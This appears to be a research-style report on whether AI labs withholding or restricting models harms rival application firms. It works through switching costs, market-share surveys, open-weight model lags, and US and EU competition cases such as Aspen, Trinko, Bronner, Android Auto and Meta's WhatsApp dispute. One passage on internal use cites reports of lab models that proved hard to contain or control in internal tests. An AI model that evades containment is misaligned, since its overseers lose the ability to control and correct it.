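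The size of the advantage depends on the next-best model a rival can buy. Suppose Anthropic had kept Fable 5.2 for Claude Code. Cursor could still have bought Opus 5.5, which scored 45.5% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, against 49.1% for Fable 5.2, and few programmers would change tools over that difference. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects, Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, so a rival application that handled whole projects would have been at a serious disadvantage.

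Withholding a model costs the provider the API sales it would have made. In the earlier example, a rival had 100,000 users, and the provider earned $10 a month on each through the API and $30 on each user of its own application. Suppose a new model would raise the API margin to $12. Releasing it would bring in $1.2 million a month from the rival's users. If the provider withholds it and 20% of the rival's users leave, the provider earns $800,000 a month from those who stay. To make up the other $400,000, it would need two-thirds of those who left to choose its own application. If the new model wouldn't have raised the API margin, one-third would be enough.

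Withholding a model that customers would pay a lot for is expensive. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, so Anthropic would probably lose a lot of revenue by keeping a model like Fable 5.2 to itself.

The advantage also fades when another lab catches up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But a provider that always has a newer model in reserve can stay ahead of its API customers even if each model's advantage is brief.

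Application firms are in more danger if several labs withhold their best models at the same time, because they can't turn to another supplier. This could happen without an agreement between the labs. Axios reported in November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. A week later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to strengthen the security around the model and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also paused the release of its next model and that its shares rose on the news. The rise could mean investors expected little harm to the business,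 but it isn't evidence of why Anthropic paused the release.

### When withholding a model is the right decision

A restriction can both protect the public and hurt rivals. Besanson suggests weighing the harm the restriction prevents against what customers lose by going without the model. Whether the provider also profits is a separate question.

Suppose an unrestricted release would lead to cyberattacks that cost $1 billion. Giving the model only to vetted defenders would prevent 80% of the damage but cost other customers $300 million in lost benefits, for a net gain of $500 million. Releasing it to everyone with safeguards would prevent only 70% of the damage but cost customers just $30 million, for a net gain of $670 million. The safeguarded release is better, although the restriction would also be better than an unrestricted release. If the safeguards aren't ready and would prevent only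 20% of the damage, the restriction is better.

This roughly describes Anthropic's move from Mythos Preview to Fable. Withholding the whole model made sense while the company had no reliable way to block hacking requests. Safety becomes a weaker explanation for such a restriction the longer it continues after safeguards are available.

A provider can have good reasons to restrict access to a dangerous model, even if doing so favours its own products. Claude Security can let customers benefit from Mythos without letting them prompt it freely. Selling the model only inside a finished product may be the safest way to sell it, but it also leaves rival security firms without the model.

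### Tests for telling safety from foreclosure

Besanson would presume that a restriction is legitimate if the provider publishes its purpose and the conditions for a wider release, and admits everyone with a comparable need. Besanson judged that Anthropic's Glasswing met these criteria in April, since Anthropic had explained its purpose, included Google and Microsoft, and planned to release similar models once it had safeguards.

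That judgement was generous about how partners were admitted. Anthropic chose the first partners itself, and its inclusion of two large competitors doesn't show that a small security firm with the same need could have joined. Anthropic improved on this in October, when it opened a three-level verification programme to applications from security teams.

A stricter assessment would also ask what the provider does with the model itself. The following table applies four tests:

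| | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Model 2, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there published criteria for access? | Purpose published, but Anthropic chose the partners | Yes, with applications open to security and biology organisations | Needed only for the first few days | No outside access |
| Can rivals get it? | Google, Microsoft and several security firms did | They can apply | Yes, except Cursor until December | No |
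| When does the restriction end? | When safeguards are ready | No end date, but Fable 5.2 is the same model with safeguards | Within days | No plan to release it |
| Does the provider use it in competing products? | Not in a product on sale | Yes, in Claude Security | Yes, but API customers can too | Staff use it for coding |

If a provider publishes its access criteria, a rejected customer can show that it met them. In June, Anthropic weakened Fable 5 for some customers without telling them, so they couldn't judge whether this was a reasonable precaution.

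The criteria must also be reasonable for a rival to accept. By default, Anthropic stores customers' inputs to Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. A hospital might accept this more easily than a firm whose prompts would be useful to Anthropic's product team. Anthropic is developing a system that would monitor requests inside the customer's infrastructure, which would remove most of this problem.

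A fixed end date could force a provider to release a dangerous model before its safeguards work. It would be better for the provider to publish a condition for release, such as a maximum share of hacking requests that get through the filters, and have an outsider review it every few months. Keeping the restriction after meeting that condition would be much harder to defend on safety grounds.

The bar on competing products needs an exception for cases like Claude Security, where a finished product is safer than the raw model. In those cases Anthropic could let rival security firms build on Mythos too, if they accept the same controls. If it refused firms that met those controls, safety would not easily explain Claude Security's advantage.

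Internal use is harder to restrict because a lab has to use a new model to test it, and may need it to find flaws in its own systems. Amodei said that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait doesn't cover other internal uses, so staff can still use the model to work on Claude Code.

The reason for withholding a model also affects which internal uses make sense. If the danger is criminal misuse, a lab can consistently withhold the model from the public and let its own programmers use it. If the danger is that the model is hard to control, heavy internal use creates much of the same risk. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models that proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. A lab that withheld such a model for that reason while its staff used it to build products would be taking the risk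 and keeping the commercial benefit. An auditor could check for this in the lab's records of which models wrote the code for Claude Code or Codex.

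## How easily application firms can switch models

A coding tool that can't get Anthropic's best model can offer OpenAI's or Google's. How much a refusal hurts therefore depends on how good the other models are and how hard it is to switch.

### Who companies buy models from

The most-quoted figures on providers' market shares come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. They show Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in 2025 and pulling further ahead in 2026:

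| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 50% | 12% | not given |
| End of 2024 | 34% | 24% | not given |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| End of 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% |

Willison (2024) quotes the firm's figures for 2023 and 2024, and Menlo Ventures (2025) gives those for mid-2025. The last two rows come from the latest annual report, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). The mid-2025 row measures usage and the later rows measure spending, so the change in measure may explain part of Anthropic's rise from 32% to 40%.

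Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The three labs' shares give 2,770 for 2025 and 4,067 for 2026. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Market shares mostly show where new spending went, so a falling share doesn't mean that customers left. Menlo estimates that companies' total spending on deploying AI grew to 5.4 times its previous level in a year. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google sold 2.3 times as much as the year before, even though its share fell from 21% to 9%.

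The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, got a very different result. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 executives at very large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their companies' spending on models. The executives expected OpenAI's share to fall only to 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each, according to The Decoder.

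Each investor found that the company it backs was ahead, but the gap also has ordinary explanations. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding start-ups, and Anthropic is strongest in coding. Many large companies also adopted OpenAI's models early and kept them because they worked well enough. Menlo ran its latest survey in September, about eight months after the other survey came out, and spending on coding agents grew enormously in between.

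Payment records don't rely on executives' memories. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 44.8% of the businesses using the payments company Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. These figures count businesses, while the two surveys count dollars. The difference matters because 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. A survey of a few hundred companies could get the shares badly wrong by missing a handful of the biggest buyers.

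### Firms that use several models

Most large companies already buy from more than one lab. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% used at least three model families in testing or production, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Ramp's figures imply that at least 28.6% of its businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is about half of the 56.8% that pay for any AI.

These surveys don't count application firms separately, but Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Harvey all run on several labs' models. Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that such non-exclusive relationships reduce the risk of foreclosure. Barnett's main example is OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, in which the lab is the dependent customer, so it is better evidence about cloud companies than about labs.

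Using several models also doesn't prove that a firm could manage without one of them. Wang and colleagues found that companies prefer OpenAI for chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic for software development and data analysis. A company that writes code with Claude and answers customers with GPT has two suppliers but may have no tested replacement for either.

Routing software makes it easier to test other models. A router such as OpenRouter gives a developer one interface to hundreds of models, so trying a new one can require little more than changing the model name in a request. OpenRouter's customers switch quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Google's models received the most requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, overtook them on August 3. On November 30, customers' spending on Google's models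 passed their spending on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). But people choose a router because they want to switch, so they probably do so much more readily than the average API customer.

A broader survey found much less switching. According to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025), only 11% of teams changed provider in the year to mid-2025, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. The low figure could mean that switching is hard, or that most teams had little reason to leave because their provider kept improving its models and cutting its prices.

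### What it costs to move

Engineers adjust an application's instructions, tool descriptions and error handling to suit one model, but much of that work carries over to another. Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026) notes that source code, tests and ordinary prompts move easily between providers, while stored memory and automations built on one company's platform don't. Several coding agents also support MCP, a shared protocol for connecting models to tools, although each agent needs its own configuration.

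The remaining work of switching matters more to small firms. Suppose it costs $100,000 to test and adjust an application for a new model, and the current provider raises its price by 5%. A firm that spends $1 million a month on tokens would save $50,000 a month by switching to avoid the increase, and would recover the cost in two months. A firm that spends $20,000 a month would save $1,000 a month and need more than eight years. Even if its simpler product cost only $10,000 to adjust, it would need ten months, and by then both labs would have released new models. A provider can therefore raise prices for small customers, who also lack negotiated discounts, with less risk of losing them.

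Firms have to repeat some of this work whenever their existing provider releases a new model. Switching providers is therefore cheapest during an upgrade, because the firm is already paying for the tests.

Prompt caching makes it expensive to switch models in the middle of a task. If an agent has 200,000 tokens in Fable 5.2's cache, rereading them costs 4 cents, while reading the same text for the first time with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $1.60. A router can choose a model cheaply at the start of a task, but changing models at every step would use up much of the savings from routing.

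Some users also ask for a model by name. Cursor's customers choose from a menu and would notice if Claude disappeared from it. They could connect their own API keys, but Popular AI notes that a customer's OpenAI key does not work with Cursor's autocomplete, automatic model choice, background agents or command-line tool. By contrast, a person complaining to an airline's chatbot usually doesn't know which model is answering, so the firm that runs it can change models overnight.

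Data agreements make switching slower when a firm's customers are banks or hospitals, which often have to approve every company that handles their records. In Menlo's 2024 survey, companies moving to a new model cited security and safety (46%) slightly more often than price (44%) or performance (42%). This obstacle has probably shrunk for the big labs, since about 80% of the executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues were comfortable using models that the labs host themselves, up from about 40% in March 2024.

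Capacity can be a harder limit. A firm that moves all its traffic in a week needs the new lab to raise its rate limits at once, and every other firm leaving the same provider will be asking for the same thing. Prepayment also discourages switching, because a firm loses money if it leaves before using the tokens it has bought. Anthropic is strict about discounts once customers have used up their prepaid tokens, and OpenAI has responded by being more flexible, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. OpenAI evidently thinks it can persuade some of Anthropic's customers to move.

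### How far open-weight models lag

An application firm that cannot get a closed model could use an open-weight one, which no supplier can withdraw after the firm has downloaded it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a closed model on public sale had reached the same score on an index of AI ability. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

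Open-weight models' lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out on November 4. The lag hasn't shrunk steadily, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average at four months for the first part of 2026, using its own index. In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached that figure for Epoch AI in October. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

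For a coding firm, the lag in open-weight models matters most on long and difficult jobs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) judges the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic successful. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line tasks, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of real software problems, Kimi K3 scored 81.2, against 86.6 for Claude Fable 5.

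The gap was larger in professional work outside coding, where Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders should prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. In a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. That difference matters to anyone building a tool to search large contracts.

A coding firm that lost all its closed models in early December could therefore have offered roughly what Claude Fable 5.1 offered in September. Programmers were glad to pay for that in September, but by December they could get Fable 5.2 in Claude Code.

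Companies' spending suggests that they care about the difference between open-weight and closed models. Open-weight models account for 19% of usage but 4% of spending, according to Menlo. Their tokens cost about 13 cents per million on average, compared with 70 cents for closed models, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网.

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that what matters is the cost of a finished task, so paying five times as much per token can be sensible. Suppose each attempt uses a million tokens, and the closed model succeeds 80% of the time and the open one 50%. A finished task then takes 1.25 attempts on average with the closed model, costing 88 cents, and two with the open one, costing 26 cents. But the open model also fails an average of once per finished task, compared with 0.25 times for the closed one.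 If a programmer spends $5 worth of time on each failure, the finished task costs $2.13 with the closed model and $5.26 with the open one. The open model is cheaper only if a failure costs less than about 82 cents to find and fix. That is plausible for sorting support tickets, where software can often check the results automatically, but not for changing a bank's payment system.

### Application firms that train their own models

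Some application firms narrow the gap by further training an open-weight model on their own kind of work. Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告：中国模型占企业开源模型支出89%* (2026). Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for others, supplied the computing infrastructure for part of the training.

Few AI developers train models further. 观察者网 reports that 10% did so in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of them relied on an outside partner. Wang and colleagues found that start-ups often adapt open-weight models, while large companies have moved towards writing better instructions and routing tasks between models.

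A firm with its own model needs the labs only for the hardest tasks, so it loses less if one refuses to supply it, but it still depends on them for those tasks. Among Ramp's customers, the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before. Unlike a start-up selling legal software, Cursor can also turn to Grok, which its owner makes. Many Cursor users had adopted Grok by September, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

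An application firm that trains its own model on open weights no longer depends on a single supplier, but it does depend on developers releasing new open-weight models. Chinese models receive 89% of what American companies spend on open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi alone receives 61%, while Meta's Llama receives 7%. The developer of an open-weight model has much less power over price than a closed lab, because other companies can run the same model. When DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output tokens in August, its customers could look for another company to host the model.

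### Where a cut-off could pay

In the earlier example, cutting off a rival paid only if more than a third of its users ended up in the provider's own application. Menlo's spending figures give a rough idea of where that could happen, if users who leave one application spread across the others in proportion to current spending:

| Market | Spending in 2026 | Leavers who would choose any lab's own application | Users who must leave for a cut-off to pay the labs as a group |
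|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0 billion | 71% | 47% |
| Chatbots and assistants | $25.0 billion | 62% | 54% |
| Human resources | $0.9 billion | at most 32% | More than all of them |
| IT support | $1.6 billion | at most 9% | More than all of them |

The bottom two rows are upper limits, because established software companies hold 68% of AI spending in human resources and 91% in IT support. Customers who left a start-up in either field would mostly go to an established company such as Workday or ServiceNow, so a lab that cut off the start-up would lose money unless the established company's product also ran on the lab's model.

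Coding has changed the most. The labs' coding agents now take 71% of the market's spending, up from about a fifth a year earlier. Competitors' sales nearly tripled in the same period, to $10 billion, so the labs have not driven them out.

A lab that cut off a rival application would gain only some of the users who left it. If Claude Code has two-thirds of the labs' coding sales, it would attract 47% of those users, and Anthropic would profit from the cut-off only if about 70% of the rival's users left. Cursor is unlikely to lose that many, because its users could choose GPT, Gemini or Grok from the same menu. Such a loss is more plausible for a small tool that runs only on Claude and whose developers need several weeks to adapt it to another model. Fewer users at large companies would probably switch to Claude Code, since 65% of the executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues preferred established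 suppliers when they had the choice.

Quietly worsening the rival's service is more likely to be profitable in coding, because it requires one-third of the customers who leave and the figure for coding is 47%. A coding firm's best protection is to test other models constantly and move its traffic when the results change.

Customer service looks safer for application firms. The start-ups Sierra and Decagon lead a market worth $2.7 billion, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). Kharazian expects this kind of work to suit cheaper and faster models, which many companies sell. Application firms can switch between these models without losing many users if few notice the change.

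A cut-off is most likely to be profitable in security testing, because open-weight models are furthest behind there. A start-up that couldn't get the labs' restricted models would have to compete with Claude Security using tools more than six months old. There are no public figures on how many of the start-up's customers would switch to Claude Security, so a cut-off may still be unprofitable.

### If every provider refused

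Brookings considers a case where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all refuse to serve the same application firm. The labs could profit from this as a group. The earlier rival with 100,000 users is worth $1 million a month in API profit. If all three labs refused to serve it, 60% of its users left and 71% of those went to the labs' own applications, the labs would earn about $1.28 million a month from the users they gained.

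Each lab would still earn more by supplying the rival while the others refused. If all three refused and split the new users equally, each would earn about $426,000 a month. A lab that kept supplying the rival could earn the whole $1 million, and could probably charge more because the rival would have no better alternative. When OpenAI gave notice to Cursor, Anthropic offered more capacity. A joint refusal would therefore need an agreement, or a reason that applied to all three labs. That reason could be evidence that the firm was copying models, or a government order like the one that made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals in June, but covering every lab.

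Open-weight models limit what labs could achieve by jointly refusing to supply a rival application firm. If the rival could switch to a good open-weight model, perhaps only 30% of its users would leave, and the labs would gain about $640,000 but lose $1 million. Brookings regards Chinese models as the way around a blockade by American companies.

The Chinese government could restrict that supply. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies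 in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). American policy is also a risk. The US government debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, Mozilla reports.

Neither government could easily take back models that firms have already downloaded, but new releases could stop. If nobody released a better open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about six months behind by late February 2027, as far as Amazon's Ergo was in early December. American developers would then have to close the gap themselves, and until they did, an application firm that all three labs had refused would lose more users.

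## What competition law reaches

An application firm that loses access to a model, or gets worse terms, can sue the lab or complain to a competition authority. American and European courts treat such cases very differently, but both let an ordinary company turn away customers and charge what it likes. The application firm first has to show that the lab has unusual power over its market.

### How much power a lab needs

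Section 2 of the US Sherman Act forbids companies to monopolize a market or attempt to. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was not enough. Courts still use his figures as a rough guide. A claim of attempted monopolization can succeed at a lower share, but the plaintiff must show a dangerous probability that the company would gain a monopoly.

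Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1991 that a company with a lasting market share of 50% is normally dominant, and the European Commission has said that dominance is unlikely below 40%.

On Menlo's figures, Anthropic had 32% of the market for model access when it cut off Windsurf in mid-2025, which is too little to show monopoly power in the United States and probably too little to show dominance in Europe. By September 2026 it had 55%, which is below Hand's doubtful range but above the European threshold. However, the Andreessen Horowitz survey put OpenAI's share at 56%, and a court would want sales records rather than investors' surveys. The court would also ask how long the lead is likely to last, since OpenAI's share fell by half in the 18 months before Anthropic cut off Windsurf.

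A firm could argue that Claude is a market of its own. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1992 about repairs to Kodak's copiers, because people who had already bought the machines could not cheaply change brands. A small start-up that had built everything around Claude might persuade a court of this, but Cursor, which offers its users a choice of models, probably couldn't.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together take about 95% of the spending in Menlo's latest figures. American law does not treat them as joint monopolists unless they have an agreement. European law allows for "collective dominance", but an authority would have to show that the labs behave as one company, which is hard when Anthropic offers Cursor more capacity within hours of OpenAI's notice.

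### Refusing to supply under American law

The best American precedent for a customer that a supplier has dropped is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The defendant owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. Then it ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets, even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11%. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the defendant because it had given up sales and annoyed its own customers, apparently just to hurt a smaller rival.

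The Supreme Court has been much less sympathetic to such claims since *Aspen*. In *Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival phone company complained that Verizon was slow to connect rivals to its network. The Court dismissed the case and placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of what the Sherman Act forbids. Verizon sold these connections only because a 1996 statute forced it to, so its reluctance did not show that it was sacrificing profit to harm rivals. The Court also warned that forced sharing discourages investment and requires judges to set prices, which they are ill suited to do.

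*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) is closer to the AI case. Microsoft let outside developers use a feature of Windows 95 and then withdrew access, which hurt Novell's WordPerfect, a word processor that competed with Microsoft Word. A federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft. Neil Gorsuch, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that a refusal to deal with a rival breaks the law only if it would be irrational apart from the harm it does to competition. He found no sign that Microsoft had given up short-term profit, since its own office programs stood to gain.

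A claim by Windsurf would meet the first condition in *Aspen*, because Anthropic had chosen to sell to it. The claim would fail because Anthropic's market share is too small, and probably also because Anthropic made no real sacrifice. Anthropic was short of computing capacity and could sell the same capacity to someone else, so it gave up little or nothing.

In the earlier example of a rival with 100,000 users, the cut-off that drove away 90% of them earned the provider an extra $620,000 a month immediately. A court that applied Gorsuch's test and counted all the provider's profits would find no sacrifice of profit, so the most damaging cut-off would be among the hardest to challenge.

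### The subscription gap under American law

A margin squeeze claim is no more likely to succeed. In *linkLine* (2009), small internet providers that bought wholesale lines from AT&T complained that AT&T charged them too much and its own retail customers too little. The Supreme Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals has no duty to supply them at a price that leaves them a profit. The retail price is unlawful only if it is predatory, meaning it is below cost and the company is likely to recover its losses later by raising prices.

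Cursor would therefore have to prove that Anthropic's subscriptions lose money. The estimates discussed earlier leave it unclear whether they do, so the case would depend on Anthropic's internal accounts. Even if those accounts showed a loss, Cursor would have to explain how Anthropic could later raise its fees without losing programmers to Codex.

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 bans some price discrimination between competing buyers, but it covers only goods, and access to a model is almost certainly a service.

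### The same facts in Europe

European courts have been more willing to make a dominant company keep supplying a customer. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), a chemical company stopped selling an ingredient to Zoja, an Italian maker of a tuberculosis drug, because it had decided to make the drug itself. The Court of Justice ruled that this was an abuse of its dominant position. Application firms worry about a similar case, in which a lab stops supplying its model to the maker of a coding tool because the lab has decided to sell its own.

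For a customer asking for access for the first time, the Court set a much stricter test in *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court held that the larger publisher could refuse unless refusal would eliminate all competition from the smaller one, refusal had no objective justification, and the network was indispensable, meaning it had no actual or potential substitute. The small newspaper lost because it could reach readers by post and through shops, and an application firm with three labs to choose from would lose for the same reason.

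The *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025 narrowed the reach of *Bronner*. Android Auto shows phone apps on a car's screen, and Google had refused to admit an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers. The Court held that when a dominant company has developed a platform for others to use as well as itself, an app's maker does not need to prove that access is indispensable. The maker need only show that access would make the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal could harm competition. The owner can still refuse if admitting the app would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it has to adapt the platform within a reasonable time, and it may charge a fair price for the work.

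Labs built their APIs for others to use, so the *Android Auto* judgment probably applies to them, and Cursor would not need to show that it can't survive without Claude. But the judgment leaves a lab with a lighter duty to supply a model it has never sold to outsiders, such as Anthropic's Model 2, which gives labs a reason to keep more models internal. A lab could also defend a refusal on security grounds, for example by citing distillation, which OpenAI has complained about. Windsurf's claim would still fail in Europe on the question of dominance, and Anthropic could add that it did not have enough computing capacity to serve everyone.

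The difference from American law is greatest for margin squeezes. For several years Deutsche Telekom charged competitors more for access to its telephone lines than it charged its own customers for phone service. The Commission fined it €12.6 million in 2003, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2010, although the German regulator had approved the wholesale prices. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), a Swedish case, the Court added that a squeeze can be an abuse even if the company has no duty to supply its rivals and the input isn't indispensable. The test is whether an equally efficient competitor could make a profit at the dominant company's prices, and whether the squeeze could harm competition.

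In the middle group of the earlier example, the average subscriber to a $100 Claude plan used $310 of tokens at API prices, which squeezed the rival but left Anthropic $22.50. If Anthropic were dominant and had to end the squeeze, it could cut the rival's token prices by 68%, so that the rival paid $100 for the same tokens. Anthropic would then earn $22.50 on those tokens, the same as from its own subscriber. But it could also comply by raising the subscription to $310 or shrinking the allowance, either of which would leave programmers worse off.

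An authority would first have to establish that Anthropic is dominant and obtain its data on discounts and usage. It would also have to decide how much of the subscription fee pays for Claude Code, since the subscription also includes the chatbot.

### Lever by lever

The table sets out how each of a provider's five levers would fare, leaving aside the question of proof.

| Lever | United States | European Union |
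|---|---|---|
| High API price and cheap subscription | Lawful unless the subscription is below cost and the lab can recover the loss | An abuse if the lab is dominant and an equally efficient rival can't make a profit |
| Slower or worse service | Lawful unless the lab has a duty to supply | Can amount to a refusal, if the lab is dominant |
| New models late, or never | No duty to share a new product | Unsettled where the lab's API is otherwise open |
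| Ban on competing products | Unlawful only if harm to competition outweighs the benefits | Open to challenge even if the lab isn't dominant |
| Termination | Unlawful only in rare cases like *Aspen* | An abuse if the lab is dominant and has no good reason |

The closest American precedent on timing is *Berkey Photo* (1979). Kodak, which then dominated the film market, released a new film and a camera to go with it without warning other camera makers, and a federal appeals court held that it had no duty to warn them. By the same logic, OpenAI could give GPT-5.3-Codex to its own users 19 days before API customers even if it had a monopoly.

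The European entry on competing products reflects Article 101, which covers agreements that restrict competition and doesn't require dominance. The EU exempts most agreements between a supplier and a customer if neither has more than 30% of its market. In Menlo's figures, Anthropic's share has been above 30% since mid-2025, so Anthropic can't rely on the exemption for its ban on building competing products. The ban could still be lawful. It would be fairly easy to defend a ban on training rival models with Claude's answers, and harder to defend one that covered legal software or coding tools.

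### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The closest case so far to a dispute over model access concerns WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Businesses connect to WhatsApp through an API, for example to confirm bookings. AI companies used the same API to let people message assistants such as ChatGPT, Luzia (from the Spanish company Elcano) and Poke (from a Californian start-up) as they would any other contact. In March 2025 Meta began adding its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe.

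On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its WhatsApp API terms to ban AI providers from offering their technology on WhatsApp when it was the main service rather than an incidental feature, a distinction Meta would make "in its sole discretion". A restaurant could still use AI to take orders. The ban applied to newcomers at once, while companies already on WhatsApp had until January 15, 2026. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) recorded that OpenAI offered to share the cost of the infrastructure and that Elcano asked Meta to exempt some types of message. Neither proposal succeeded.

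The Italian authority had been investigating Meta since July for building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It widened the case in November, and in December, ten weeks after Meta changed its terms, it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the investigation continued, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025). It thought the ban in those terms could limit access to the market for chatbots and do serious and irreparable harm before a final decision.

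The European Commission opened its own investigation on December 4, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. After it sent Meta its formal objections in February, Meta readmitted rival assistants on March 4, for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, so they remained shut out in practice. Hancock reported in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta then offered a free month in May.

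On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 15. The Commission found that Meta appeared to be dominant in consumer messaging and to have abused its position by refusing access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties" (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). If Meta disobeys, it could be fined up to 10% of its yearly turnover. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

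Italy closed its case the same month because the Commission had extended its investigation to Italy (MLex, *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case*, 2026). Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. No ruling has been reported. The Commission has since published its full decision, in which it rejects Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban and that the fee restored real access (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

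The appeal could decide how much *Android Auto* helps application firms. Luzia has had its own phone app since January 2024, and most people use ChatGPT outside WhatsApp, so WhatsApp is hardly indispensable to either. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, a law firm's analysis, expects indispensability to be a central question in the final decision. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a post on the publisher's competition law blog, argues that *Android Auto* already settles the matter against Meta, because Meta built the API for others to use. Wolters Kluwer's view fits the judgment better, and the Commission describes the API in similar terms. But courts have overruled the Commission on interim orders before. In 2001 a court suspended its order against the data company IMS Health within months, and the Commission later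 withdrew it.

If the order stands, it will show that a company can't open an API, launch a competing product and then close the API or price rivals out of it. Application firms fear something similar from the labs. The main difference is dominance, since WhatsApp's users stay because their friends use it, while an application firm's customers don't care which models other firms buy.

OpenAI took part in the Italian case as one of the companies Meta was shutting out, and eight months after the hearing it gave Cursor notice. The two positions are compatible because Meta appears dominant in messaging, while Cursor had Claude, Gemini and Grok as alternatives.

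### Speed and the missing benchmark

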